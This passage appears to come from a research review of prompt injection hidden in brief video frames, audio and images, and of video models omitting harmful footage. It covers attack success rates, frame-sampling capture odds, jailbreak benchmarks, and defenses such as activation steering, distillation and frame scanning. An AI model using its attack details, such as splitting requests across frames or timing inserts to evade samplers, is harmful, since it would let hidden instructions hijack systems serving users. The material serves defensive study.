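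The test command was to print a string of ten random characters, with a new string for each sample. The command is harmless, and success is easy to score because a model would almost never produce the string by chance. Lu and colleagues go too far when they argue that an attacker who can force a model to print chosen text can achieve nearly any goal. A model might print a meaningless string and still refuse to approve a loan or send an email.

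The study reports three measures:

- **Attacker instruction accuracy (AIA)** is the share of responses that contain the attacker's complete string.
- **Attacker instruction following rate (AIFR)** also counts partial attempts, meaning responses that reproduce at least eight consecutive characters of the string.
- **User instruction accuracy (UIA)** is the share of responses that contain the correct answer to the user's question.

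The two accuracies have the same form:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[Aᵢ ⊆ Oᵢ],

where N is the number of samples, Aᵢ is the expected text, Oᵢ is the model's response, and the bracket counts 1 if the response contains the text and 0 otherwise. A response that answers the question and also prints the string therefore counts towards both. The AIFR is the closest of the three to a following rate, although it would count any sample in which the text never reached the model as a failure to follow.

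Each type of media had 1,000 test samples. The researchers used Qwen2-VL-7B for images and video and Kimi-Audio-7B for audio, where a synthetic voice spoke the instruction. Their defense is also called ARGUS.

| Measure | Image | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA, no defense | 25.1% | 28.2% | 12.6% |
| AIA, ARGUS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| AIFR, no defense | 26.8% | 29.9% | 16.6% |
| AIFR, ARGUS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
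| UIA without injection, no defense | 49.6% | 37.6% | 65.7% |
| UIA with injection, no defense | 30.9% | 25.4% | 45.6% |
| UIA with injection, ARGUS | 46.3% | 37.8% | 58.0% |

Without a defense, the video model at least partly followed the instruction in 29.9% of samples, and its accuracy on the user's questions fell from 37.6% to 25.4%. If following the instruction simply replaced the answer, losing that share of answers at random would reduce accuracy to 26.4%. This is close to the actual figure, so the model mostly seems to have answered as usual when it didn't follow the instruction. In audio, the same calculation gives 54.8%, but actual accuracy was 45.6%, so the spoken instruction also disrupted responses that didn't follow it.

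A newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, followed the video instruction in 16.8% of samples. Both are small open models that are now well behind the frontier.

### Steering a model back to the user

The defense builds on an experiment with the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing an input. The classifiers that Lu and colleagues used to tell which instruction a model was following are linear probes, one for each layer, trained on the activations at the last token. Each has the form

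P(a) = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the score into a probability. A high probability means that the model is following the attacker.

Each training input already included an answer, so the probes could have achieved high accuracy just by recognising which kind of answer it was. The researchers therefore changed the activations while the model was writing its own answer. They replaced the activation a with a + αv, where α sets the strength of the change and v points along the probe's weights, either towards following the attacker or away from it.

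Shifting the model's activations away from the attacker direction in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, made the model answer more user questions correctly and follow fewer injected instructions. Shifting them toward the attacker direction had the opposite effect. This is better evidence than the probes' accuracy because it shows that the direction affects what the model does.

A strong enough push reduced the AIA to zero, but accuracy on the user's questions didn't fully return to its level without injection, and it fell again when the push became too strong. Lu and colleagues suspect that the direction partly overlaps with one that makes the model less useful in general. They trained more probes at right angles to the first and found at least two directions with accuracy above 95% for each type of media. A defender can look for a combination of these directions that stops the attack with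 less damage to the model's usefulness.

### The defense in three stages

ARGUS runs while the model produces its answer:

1. **Detection.** A probe in an early layer classifies the input as clean or injected. If it is clean, the steering stage stays off.
2. **Steering.** For injected inputs, the system pushes the activations towards following the user. In video it does this in four middle layers.
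3. **Filtering.** At the last token, a probe in a late layer checks which instruction the model followed. If it was the attacker's, the system replaces the answer with a refusal.

To choose the steering direction, the researchers froze the model and searched for the mix of probe directions that made correct answers most likely. The first token gets a push of fixed strength. After that, the system calculates the smallest push that moves the activations safely to the user's side:

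α = max(0, (w · a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²).

Here τ is a safety margin, based on how far activations typically lie from the probe's dividing line when the model follows the user. If the activations are already beyond the margin, α is zero and the system does not change them.

The table compares ARGUS with five other defenses on video. The added time is per sample.

| Defense | AIFR | UIA with injection | UIA without injection | Added time |
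|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 25.4% | 37.6% | None |
| Warning in the system prompt | 28.9% | 25.4% | 37.0% | 15 ms |
| Prompt to ignore embedded instructions | 35.1% | 21.8% | 36.1% | 3 ms |
| Random noise | 12.8% | 18.7% | 23.3% | 2 ms |
| Removal by a video-editing model | 1.7% | 32.5% | 32.9% | 9.6 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 1.8% | 35.9% | 37.2% | None |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 37.8% | 37.6% | 6 ms |

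Telling the model to ignore embedded instructions made it follow them more often, perhaps because the warning made them more prominent. Hong and colleagues found a larger effect with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, where two kinds of warning raised the video following rate from 18.7% to 32.8% and 39.2%. Larger models may handle such warnings better, but a defender would need to test a warning before relying on it.

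The detector scored perfectly on the test set, but it could have learned to recognise slides of text instead of instructions. Every injected video contained a three-second slide of text, and the researchers didn't insert harmless slides into the clean videos for comparison. In practice the detector would have to process many videos with title cards, and a brief injection might give it only one frame to analyse.

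### Retests with other tasks and instructions

Hong and colleagues reran the benchmark on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. ARGUS again nearly eliminated the attack in video. The 3-billion-parameter model followed the inserted instructions in 0.8% of cases, and the 7-billion-parameter model in 0.6%. However, the video version of ARGUS lowered the smaller model's average accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks from 58% to 24%. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 51% to 48% on a video question set.

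Much of the loss came from the final filter refusing ordinary answers. The exact losses are uncertain because Hong and colleagues approximated part of the defense using stored responses and were comparing it with their own method. Still, one would expect this pattern from a filter trained only on one narrow benchmark.

They also measured how much an injection influences a model that doesn't obey it. They compared the model's next-token probabilities on the attacked video with those on a copy in which the inserted clip was blacked out. A score of zero means the insert has no influence. For the smaller model, the video score was 3.41 without a defense and 0.62 with ARGUS, so the insert still affected the wording or content of some answers.

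Their own method, ERASE, trains the model to answer as if the insert were blank. One copy of the model, the student, receives the attacked video. A frozen copy, the teacher, receives the same video with black frames in place of the instruction. At each token t of the student's answer, training reduces the difference

ℓₜ = KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The trained model needs no information about where an insert is.

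ERASE reduced the influence score to 0.011, and neither model size followed the instruction in any of the 1,000 test videos, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Accuracy on other tasks stayed within a point of the original model's. Hong and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the defense.

A further test replaced the random-string command with 75 varied instructions, such as changing the language of the answer, and kept them on screen for about five seconds. These are the undefended following rates:

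| Model and media | Random string | Varied instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, video | 29.0% | 16.4% |
| 7B, video | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| 7B, image | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| 7B, audio | 12.4% | 59.2% |

The audio result shows how misleading a single test command can be. Comparing the two video columns doesn't show the effect of duration, because the three-second and five-second tests also used different instructions and different scoring, with a language model as the judge for the varied set.

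### From three seconds to three frames

A three-second insert usually appears in several sampled frames, while a three-frame insert appears in one at most, except at very high sampling rates. These are the numbers for a one-minute video at 30 frames per second:

| Sampling scheme | Sampled frames with three-second text | Sampled frames with three-frame text |
|---|---|---|
| 8 even frames | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
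| 16 even frames | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 32 even frames | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 per second | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 per second | 6 | 0 or 1 |
| 5 per second | 15 | 0 or 1 |
| 10 per second | 30 | 1 |

Lu and colleagues don't give their sampling rate, but with short clips the text would nearly always have reached the model. A 15-second clip with a three-second insert lasts 18 seconds, so even if the model received only eight evenly spaced frames, they would be 2.25 seconds apart and at least one would show the text. The 29.9% is therefore probably close to the rate at which the model follows inserted instructions that reach it. To estimate the success rate for a three-frame insert, one would have to multiply that figure by the probability that sampling captures the insert, which is 10% at one frame per second.

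It's less clear whether models would follow the instruction at the same rate. The text takes up about a sixth of the sampled frames in the 18-second video, compared with a sixtieth for a single captured frame in a one-minute clip. The subtitle experiment suggests this difference may not matter much, since ten copies of a request worked as well as fifty, but it didn't test one copy. Merging tokens between frames is also more likely to damage text in a single frame than text that fills several identical frames.

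Extra copies of an instruction seem to help when the text is hard to read. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) hid text in still images by changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. One copy produced the attacker's chosen result 26.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for eight copies of the same size. When the researchers allowed changes of up to 16 levels, eight copies worked no better than four. In video, a single frame might therefore be nearly as effective as a three-second slide if its text is large and clear, but much less effective if the text is barely legible.

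### What still images suggest about current models

Once software has sampled a frame containing the brief text, the model's task resembles reading an instruction in a still image, except that other frames surround it. Still-image tests are useful because they cover much newer models than the video tests. The attack in *Repeat-After-Me* tried to make a model call a tool. It succeeded 47% of the time against Claude-Opus-4.7 and GPT-5.5, and 85% of the time against Gemini-3.1-Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three.

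Those figures measure success over repeated steps in which the attack adapts, not success on a single attempt. The median successful attack took 17 steps against Claude-Opus-4.7, 12 against GPT-5.5 and one against Gemini-3.1-Pro. This helps explain why vendors' figures look so much lower, such as averages of about 3% to 4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. If each attempt had an independent 3.5% chance of success, at least one in 20 attempts would succeed about half the time.

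Small letters protected some models but not others. At a font size of 8 pixels, the attack's success rate fell to 7% against Claude-Opus-4.7 and 5% against GPT-5.5, but was still 76% against Gemini-3.1-Pro. GPT-5.5 followed the text 13% of the time at 10 pixels and 34% at 12. Video software often shrinks letters to around this size, as OpenAI's low-detail setting does in the earlier example. A developer's choice of resolution could therefore considerably change how often a model follows inserted text, even with the same model and video. Nagaraja and colleagues found a similar threshold in photographs. Their attack almost never worked below a certain letter size, but succeeded in 27% of 800 trials at a slightly larger size and 38% at the next.

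The rate at which a model follows text in still images sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate for video. With the random-string command, the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model followed the text in 4.8% of images and 29.0% of videos. But the image version put the text in a strip beside a picture, while the video version filled whole frames with it. A flashed frame may also consist entirely of text, which makes it more like the video version.

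The success of an attack also depends on the user's task. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the false answer shown on screen for 41% of multiple-choice questions on one video benchmark, but for only 1.5% of the visual questions on another. The same study tested a command-like attack on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which had to choose a robot's next task from camera images and a spoken instruction. A second voice naming a different task changed the choice in 25% of trials, and adding matching text to one camera image raised this to 70%.

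Frame sampling would also slow down an adaptive attack that uses brief text in video. If the sampler has a 10% chance of capturing the text in each upload, an attack that needs 17 steps on a still image would need about 170 uploads on average, assuming each step must reach the model once. The attacker couldn't easily tell whether an attempt had failed because the model ignored the text or because the sampler missed it. This protection is much weaker if the attacker can run the same model privately and choose which frames it receives.

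## Experiments on visible content that models leave out

Omission is the reverse of temporal prompt injection, because the model fails to mention something viewers can plainly see in a video. Cao and colleagues released the main study of this problem, *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, in August 2025 and later presented it at AAAI 2026, an AI conference. They inserted harmful footage into ordinary videos and asked models whether it was there. Their results show how much of a video's content can be lost before the model answers, but they can't show whether a model would obey brief text, because the study required footage that people can see and excluded single-frame flashes.

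### Harmful footage in plain view

The researchers took 200 videos from a public dataset and paired each with a clip of violence, crime or pornography, using ten clips per category. They added the clip in one of three ways:

- It replaced four seconds of the video at a random point.
- It played in the bottom-right corner of every frame, at a fifth of the frame's width and height, or 4% of its area.
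- It covered every frame as a transparent layer at 50% opacity.

They then asked five open models a direct question, such as whether the video contained violence. The Harmful Omission Rate (HOR) is the share of altered videos for which the model answered no. The table gives averages over the three categories.

| Model | Four-second clip | Corner | Transparent layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95% | 90% | 82% |
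| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The lowest HOR for any single combination was 41%, for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B with pornography in the corner. For violence, the HOR was at least 90% in every test.

The researchers chose settings they considered clearly visible, but they didn't check this with viewers. Such a check is needed for a half-transparent layer over moving footage, though hardly for a full-frame clip lasting four seconds.

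The paper is mainly about summaries, but the HOR measures wrong answers to a direct question. A request for a summary gives no hint about what to look for, so models could omit content even more often there. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) found that the task had a large effect on what models mentioned in still images. The researchers added a translucent disc to chest scans and gave four models one of two tasks. When asked to count ribs, the models mentioned the disc in 0% to 70% of responses, depending on the model. When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected, they mentioned it in 67% to 96%.

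The HOR can also overstate what a model has missed. A model that tends to answer no to questions about violence will get a high HOR whatever its input contains. Ruling this out requires knowing how often each model answers yes when the harmful clip fills the whole video, but Cao and colleagues enlarged the clip to full size only for LLaVA-Video-7B.

Some of the yes answers were probably lucky guesses. The paper gives nine examples in which a model correctly answered yes and the researchers then asked it for the time, place and content of the harmful scene. All nine time ranges were wrong, and one began at 102 minutes in a video less than three minutes long. Most of the descriptions matched either harmless parts of the original footage or nothing in the video.

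### Size, opacity and length

Making the corner clip larger helped some models. With LLaVA-Video-7B, the HOR fell below 20% in all three categories once the clip reached half the frame's width and height, though the rate for crime still fluctuated at larger sizes. Enlarging the clip barely changed the results for VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video, but the researchers tested them only up to 30% of the frame's width and height. Raising the opacity of the transparent layer from 30% to 70% made little difference for most models.

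The researchers studied segment length by simulating only the sampler, not a model. They placed a segment at random in a 2,000-frame video, took 4, 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced frames, and repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. With 16 frames, a segment shorter than 6% of the video never appeared in more than one sampled frame. With 32 frames from an hour-long video, even a segment of three and a half minutes appears in at most two sampled frames.

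With a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, doubling the length of a video halves the chance of capturing a short clip. Cao and colleagues therefore overstate the effect of length when they describe the risk of complete omission as growing exponentially with it.

### How well the evidence supports each cause

The paper proposes three causes of omission: sparse sampling, loss of spatial detail when the model compresses visual tokens, and weak use of visual evidence when the model writes its answer.

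Sparse sampling can cause omission, but it can't explain most of the results for four-second clips. The example videos last about 1.5 to 2.75 minutes. In a two-minute video, 8 evenly spaced frames would miss a four-second clip 73% of the time, and 16 frames would miss it 47% of the time. The paper lists both settings for VideoLLaMA2, whose HOR was 97%. It lists one frame per second for LLaVA-Video, which would put the clip in four frames, yet LLaVA-Video-7B had an HOR of 95%. If the researchers used these settings, the models often received the harmful footage and still answered no.

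*Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, supports this reading. It tested eleven methods of cleaning up sampled frames on videos that had already fooled the undefended models. With 32 sampled frames, the inserted clip typically appeared in about one. After cleaning, the models detected 4.9% of the harmful clips that relied on gaps in sampling, and only 3.0% of those present in every frame.

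The evidence for loss of spatial detail is more direct. Zhu and colleagues turned off or reduced token compression in five models and retested them on corner clips and transparent layers, using two of the cleaning methods. Detection rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. The gain was 28 percentage points for VideoLLaMA3 on pornography and 17 points for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B on crime, but close to zero in several other cases.

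Compression is probably one of several reasons the models miss harmful content, since they still missed 89% of the clips when given uncompressed tokens. The researchers therefore go too far in concluding that compression is what discards the harmful evidence. But the test could understate the importance of compression, because a model trained on compressed tokens may not make good use of uncompressed ones.

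To test whether LLaVA-Video-7B makes weak use of visual evidence, Cao and colleagues compared it with its visual encoder, SigLIP. They used 100 harmless videos and 100 harmful ones per category and classified each video directly from the encoder's output. The encoder and the full model did about equally well on harmless videos, but the full model did much worse than the encoder on harmful ones. The encoder's output therefore contained information that could identify the harmful footage.

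This doesn't show where the information was lost. Token compression happens between the encoder and the language model, so the same gap would appear if compression had removed the information. A bias toward answering no would also produce high accuracy on harmless videos and low accuracy on harmful ones. The test also covered only one model.

The transparent layer provides some further support for the idea that models make weak use of visual evidence, since it fills every frame and doesn't depend on sampling or small details. But two blended scenes may simply be hard for an encoder to interpret. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, concludes that vision-language models tend to neglect the image when answering questions, which makes this cause plausible in general. Of the three causes, though, it has the least direct evidence in video.

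These omission rates are a poor guide to how often a model would miss brief text, because a written sentence is complete in one frame, while recognising violence may require several. The needle tests also showed that many models can find a single conspicuous frame among thousands when asked about it.

### Missing information and unused information

Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, a study of video analysis for social science, separate two reasons for a wrong answer. The input may lack the necessary information, or the model may receive the information and not use it. They write the process as

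Ŷ = f(R(X)),

where X is the original video, R is the procedure that turns it into input, f is the model and Ŷ is the answer. An input is sufficient if R keeps what the question requires, which researchers can partly judge before running a model. A transcript, for example, can't show whether a video contains music. To test whether a model uses a type of information, they remove it from the input and check whether the answers change.

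The study tested six open models on three datasets that people had already labelled: 603 German-language news videos from TikTok, 400 videos labelled for hate speech and 650 sitcom clips labelled for sarcasm. The researchers kept the instructions the same and varied the input. The table shows the range of scores across the six models for seven questions about the news videos, such as whether a story is about conflict. The score is macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

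| Input | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Automatic speech transcript | 0.52–0.79 |
| Transcript plus extracted on-screen text | 0.52–0.80 |
| 16 still frames plus sound | 0.71–0.76 |
| Native video, also sampled at 16 frames | 0.70–0.77 |

Two of the seven questions are about requests to viewers, one about requests to like, comment or follow on TikTok and the other about requests to visit a website or another platform. Pipal and colleagues warn that 16 frames may miss a request that appears only briefly. Extracted text is less likely to miss it because the text-recognition program reads one frame per second. The next table shows how much each model's score changed when it received frames or video instead of extracted text.

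| Model | TikTok requests, 16 stills | TikTok requests, native video | Requests to leave TikTok, native video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano Omni | +0.27 | +0.27 | −0.03 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +0.28 | +0.38 | +0.19 |

For requests on TikTok, three of the six models did much worse with extracted text, though all six should have done better if missed frames were the main problem. False alarms may be one reason. Human coders found such requests in 24% of the videos, and the models' median estimate was 28 percentage points too high with extracted text and 2 points too low with 16 stills. These are net figures, so missed requests and false alarms can cancel out.

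Gemma 4 12B's results also suggest that missed frames aren't the whole explanation. Its score for TikTok requests was 0.10 higher with native video than with stills, although both inputs contained 16 frames.

In a separate test on 150 news videos, raising the number of frames from 16 to 32 changed the average score by at most 0.01, and cutting it to four lowered the score by up to 0.04. But the average covers all seven questions, most of which don't depend on brief text, so the effect on requests to viewers could be larger.

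Sound is a clearer example of information that a model receives but doesn't use. Both Gemma models transcribed English speech well, but when asked whether short audio clips contained music, they answered yes for at most 2% of the clips. Human coders had found music in 72% of the full videos. Models also rarely did better when given the same information as both extracted text and frames than when given only the more useful of the two.

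The study doesn't report how long the requests to viewers stayed on screen, and some of them were spoken, so it can't provide a capture probability for brief text. Its text extraction would miss a three-frame insert about nine times out of ten, as would a model that samples one frame per second.

### Newer models and denser sampling

Commercial models also miss content in ordinary uploads. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compared models' verdicts with those of human annotators on 300 videos. Gemini missed 42% of the harmful videos when given the video file and 48% when given frames. Qwen missed 76% either way. Some of these misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

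*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models and short events. Its benchmark has 1,000 videos, each with a question whose answer depends on something brief, such as an object falling or a button flashing. The researchers timed 609 relevant events in a sample of 300 questions, and 88% lasted no more than a second. People answered 84% of a sample of questions correctly. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%, and GPT-5.4 scored 20.4%. The study didn't include Gemini 4 or GPT-6 Astra.

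Sampling more frames helped some models. Gemini-3.1-Pro's score rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, then fell to 36.6% at sixteen. Qwen3.5-27B gained less than two points over the same range. Nearly half the questions require a count, which a model can get wrong without missing the event entirely. The 135 questions about whether something happened, or what changed, are a better measure of omission. On those, Gemini-3.1-Pro improved from 33% to 42% at five frames per second, while Gemini-3-Flash fell from 41% to 34%.

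Liu and colleagues also had people check whether the sampled frames contained enough evidence to answer each question. At eight frames per second, the frames sampled for each of four open models contained enough evidence for at least 278 of the 300 questions, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. Missing frames are therefore a problem at low sampling rates, but most errors remain even when the needed frames are included.

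Choosing frames by their relevance to the question didn't solve the problem. With 64 frames per video, one such method captured 567 of the 609 events, while even spacing captured 582. In the AAAI version of their paper, Cao and colleagues tried denser sampling, relevance-based sampling and checks by a second model, but the HOR remained between 71% and 95%.

Larger models aren't reliably better. In *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), a test of simple event tracking, the 32- and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL reported too few events, while the 8-billion-parameter version reported far too many.

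### The trade-off between omission and exposure

The table gives rough estimates of the benefits and drawbacks of denser sampling, combining Moment-Video's results with the probability of capturing a three-frame insert at 30 frames per second.

| | 1 frame per second | 8 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Brief events clearly shown in the sampled frames | 42–44% | 90–97% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy | 26.9% | 36.3% |
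| Capture probability of a three-frame insert | 10% | 80% |

In this comparison, accuracy rises by about a third, while exposure to the insert rises eightfold. If models followed the captured instruction at the same rate, the attack would also succeed eight times as often. That rate might fall, because one captured frame would be one of 480 in a one-minute clip instead of one of 60. No published experiment seems to have measured this.

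The trade-off gets worse as the visible content gets shorter. To guarantee at least one frame of a scene lasting D seconds, a system must sample at intervals no longer than D. At an interval of D, it has a d/D probability of capturing text shown for d seconds. A system that only needs to catch four-second scenes can sample every four seconds, and would capture the three-frame insert 2.5% of the time. Catching every one-second event raises that to 10%, and catching every half-second event to 20%.

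One frame often isn't enough to recognise an event, so a moderator may reasonably want a higher sampling rate. Raising the rate adds little exposure to brief instructions if it stays below one frame per second. At eight frames per second, a system captures most three-frame inserts, so its developer should assume that brief instructions will reach the model.

The same trade-off applies to using a second model to check more frames if that model can also read and follow instructions. Cao and colleagues suggest passing randomly chosen frames to an image-language model, which would expose that model to any injected text in them. A conventional image classifier can check many more frames without this risk because it only returns labels. It could flag a violent scene that the video model never received, though it might still mislabel a frame altered by an attacker.

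## Benchmarks and audits that can reveal brief instructions

Three large safety benchmarks for video models together contain about 11,000 videos, but none tests instructions shown too briefly for a viewer to read. So a developer who wants to know whether a system is vulnerable has to test it directly. Most of the tools for this already exist, although researchers built many of them for other purposes.

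### What the benchmarks vary

*Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,132 synthetic ten-second videos with two typed requests, for 2,264 pairs in total. One request is openly harmful, and the other sounds harmless but refers to something dangerous in the video. On average, 24 models gave harmful answers to 39.1% of the openly harmful requests and 67.2% of the harmless-sounding ones. The rate for the harmless-sounding requests ranged from 19.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 86.5% for MiniCPM-o 2.6. The user supplies both the video and the request, so the benchmark tests jailbreaking rather than prompt injection. The dangerous content is in the footage, not in on-screen text.

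When the number of sampled frames was raised from 1 to 64, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rate on harmless-sounding requests rose from 66.9% to 77.2%, and LLaVA-Video-72B's rate on openly harmful requests rose from 52.0% to 72.0%. A video generator made each clip by animating a still picture of the harmful subject, so the subject should be visible from the start, and better capture probably doesn't explain the increases. Some models may instead comply more when they receive more frames, and anyone who tests injection at several sampling rates has to allow for that.

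MCV SafetyBench, the dataset from *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, contains 2,920 videos covering 1,460 harmful requests. Each request has two versions of an eight-second video, one of which shows the request as text along the bottom. Every video joins four two-second clips of different scenes, and the models received four frames per second. With the request written in the video, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 69% with one clip to 80% with four. The rate rose by less than four percentage points for the other seven open models.

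One control experiment comes close to testing duration. The researchers replaced the footage with a repeated image of the written request and made versions one, two, three and four clips long, or roughly two to eight seconds. Success changed by less than four points for each of the four models tested. This fits the earlier subtitle experiment, in which a harmful request worked about as well in one second as in five. But even the shortest version put the text in about eight sampled frames, so the result doesn't show how models respond to text in a single frame.

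The broadest of the three benchmarks is Trust-videoLLMs, which Wang, Chen and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026 in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*. Its 30 tasks and 6,955 videos cover truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first of 23 models, all of which are now old. The task called "Text Impact on Video Understanding" adds spelling mistakes, grammatical errors and stray symbols to the typed question and leaves the video unchanged.

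Another task replaces 10% to 20% of each of 100 harmless videos (6 to 12 seconds of a one-minute clip) with pornography, violence or hate speech. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports scores of 96.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 73.2% for GPT-4o. The score is the average of the model's refusal rate and two ratings of how harmless its answers are. ShareGPT4Video-8B refused only 2% of the time but scored 66.9%, because its answers contained little toxic language. The score can't distinguish a model that handled the inserted footage safely from one that never received it, because both would write harmless descriptions.

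The privacy tasks come closest to testing brief text. They use YouTube videos in which private information, such as a licence plate, a delivery address or a phone screen, is visible only briefly. GPT-4o averaged 79.7% on questions about this information, and some open models scored below 30%. However, the researchers didn't vary how long the information was visible, and text such as a licence plate isn't an instruction to the model.

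### Filtering frames as images

MCV SafetyBench also tests a defense. Before processing a video, the system picks one frame at random and asks the same model whether that image is safe. If the model refuses, the system blocks the video. Across four models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 67.3% to 17.4%. The rate fell from 73.2% to 0.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only from 65.3% to 29.7% for InternVL3.5-8B. The comparison includes only harmful videos, so it doesn't measure how often the defense blocks safe ones.

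One frame is enough in that test because the written request stays on screen. For the three-frame insert in a one-minute clip, a randomly chosen frame would contain the text only 0.17% of the time. Even a filter that received the right frame might let it through, because the filter looks for harmful content and an instruction to approve a loan application isn't violent, sexual or illegal on its face.

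Checking frames separately can also miss a request that is split across them. In *SceneJail*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful requests on objects in generated scenes, such as notebooks and whiteboards. In one version they divided the request into pieces shown in succession, so no frame contained all of it. The attack still succeeded 72.3% of the time under strict image filtering. A filter therefore needs to join text from neighbouring frames before checking it.

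### Five audit methods

An audit can combine five methods, each used to answer a different question. The resources required, listed below, are for a one-minute clip at 30 frames per second, sampled once per second.

| Method | What it can establish | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rate scan with text recognition | Whether the file contains brief text | Published for sampled frames; its use on every frame is an inference | 1,800 frames to read |
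| Outlier detection | Where a frame differs sharply from its neighbours | Published for forged video and camera spoofing; its use on brief text is an inference | 1,799 comparisons |
| Frame logging | Whether the model received the text | Partly published, in research systems | 60 stored images |
| Shifted sampling points | Whether the answer depends on which frames the software takes | Inferred from how samplers work | 10 to 22 model runs |
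| Paired runs | Whether the text changed the answer | Published for text added to the prompt; its use on brief text is an inference | At least 2 model runs |

#### Scanning every frame for text

Text is so common in ordinary videos that its presence alone is not a useful warning of an injected instruction. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports that EasyOCR, a text-recognition program, found text in the frames selected for 782 of 900 questions about long videos.

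Duration is a better signal. A scanner could flag any text that stays on screen for less than five-sixths of a second (25 frames at 30 frames per second), Netflix's minimum for a subtitle.

This rule would still raise false alarms. A sign may be readable for only a few frames as the camera turns, and advertisements and title sequences often flash words on purpose. The text-recognition program may also read one caption slightly differently in each frame, which makes it look like a series of very short captions. Grouping similar readings from the same part of the picture should remove many of these alarms. A person can usually settle the rest by looking at the still image.

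The scan can miss faint or unusual lettering, and it can't find words made of moving noise. It won't flag an instruction that stays on screen long enough to look like a normal caption. It has to run on the same copy of the file that the model receives.

Processing time depends mainly on the recognition program. At 30 frames per second and an assumed 50 milliseconds per frame, a one-minute clip takes 90 seconds to process and an hour-long video takes an hour and a half. A faster system could compare neighbouring frames first and read only those that have changed.

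Finding the text doesn't stop a model from following it. *Repeat-After-Me* tested defenses in which GPT-5-mini extracts the text from a still image and passes it to the main model along with the image. The table shows the attack success rates for the three main models.

| Defense | Attack success rates |
|---|---|
| Extracted text, with any detected injection left out | 38%, 19%, 46% |
| The same, plus a warning to ignore instructions found only in the image | 32%, 3%, 16% |
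| All extracted text, marked before and after as untrusted data | 21%, 6%, 5% |

Leaving the injection out of the extracted text was the weakest of these defenses, probably because the main model still received the image containing the instruction. For video, this suggests that a system should remove or blank the suspicious frame as well as clean up the transcript. A conventional text-recognition program is preferable as the scanner because it can't follow instructions.

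#### Finding frames unlike their neighbours

Security researchers have used a simple frame comparison to detect false images in a car's camera feed. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) calculates the mean squared difference between consecutive frames:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (Iₜ − Iₜ₋₁)²,

where N is the number of pixels and Iₜ and Iₜ₋₁ are the brightness values in the current and previous frames. The detector raises an alarm if the difference is above an upper threshold, on the assumption that a scene changes little from one frame to the next. It also raises one if two frames are nearly identical, since a live camera always produces some variation.

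Edited video breaks the first assumption at every cut. A scanner can tell cuts from flashes by also comparing the frames before and after the suspicious ones, because the picture returns to roughly what it was after a flash but stays different after a cut. This test is inferred from what a flash looks like, and its accuracy on ordinary uploads is unknown. Lightning, camera flashes, strobe lights and damaged frames would trigger it. It also needs a rule for fast-cut footage, such as reporting every shot shorter than half a second.

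Small overlay text is harder to detect because it changes few pixels. Suppose letters cover 2% of the frame and change those pixels by 200 brightness levels out of 255. The MSE is 0.02 × 200² = 800, about the same as if the whole picture brightened by 28 levels. A threshold low enough to catch the letters would also flag ordinary changes in lighting. Dividing the frame into small blocks and scoring each one separately would make the letters easier to detect.

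The forensic method in *Forensic Video Analytic Software* (2024) estimates the motion between frames, models how that motion normally varies, and flags outliers as possible insertions or deletions. *A Survey On Video Forgery Detection* (2015) describes an older method that looks for signs of double encoding. It fails if an editor inserts or removes a whole group of pictures (a complete stored picture and the frames that depend on it). Double encoding would also be a poor warning sign on video platforms, which routinely re-encode harmless uploads.

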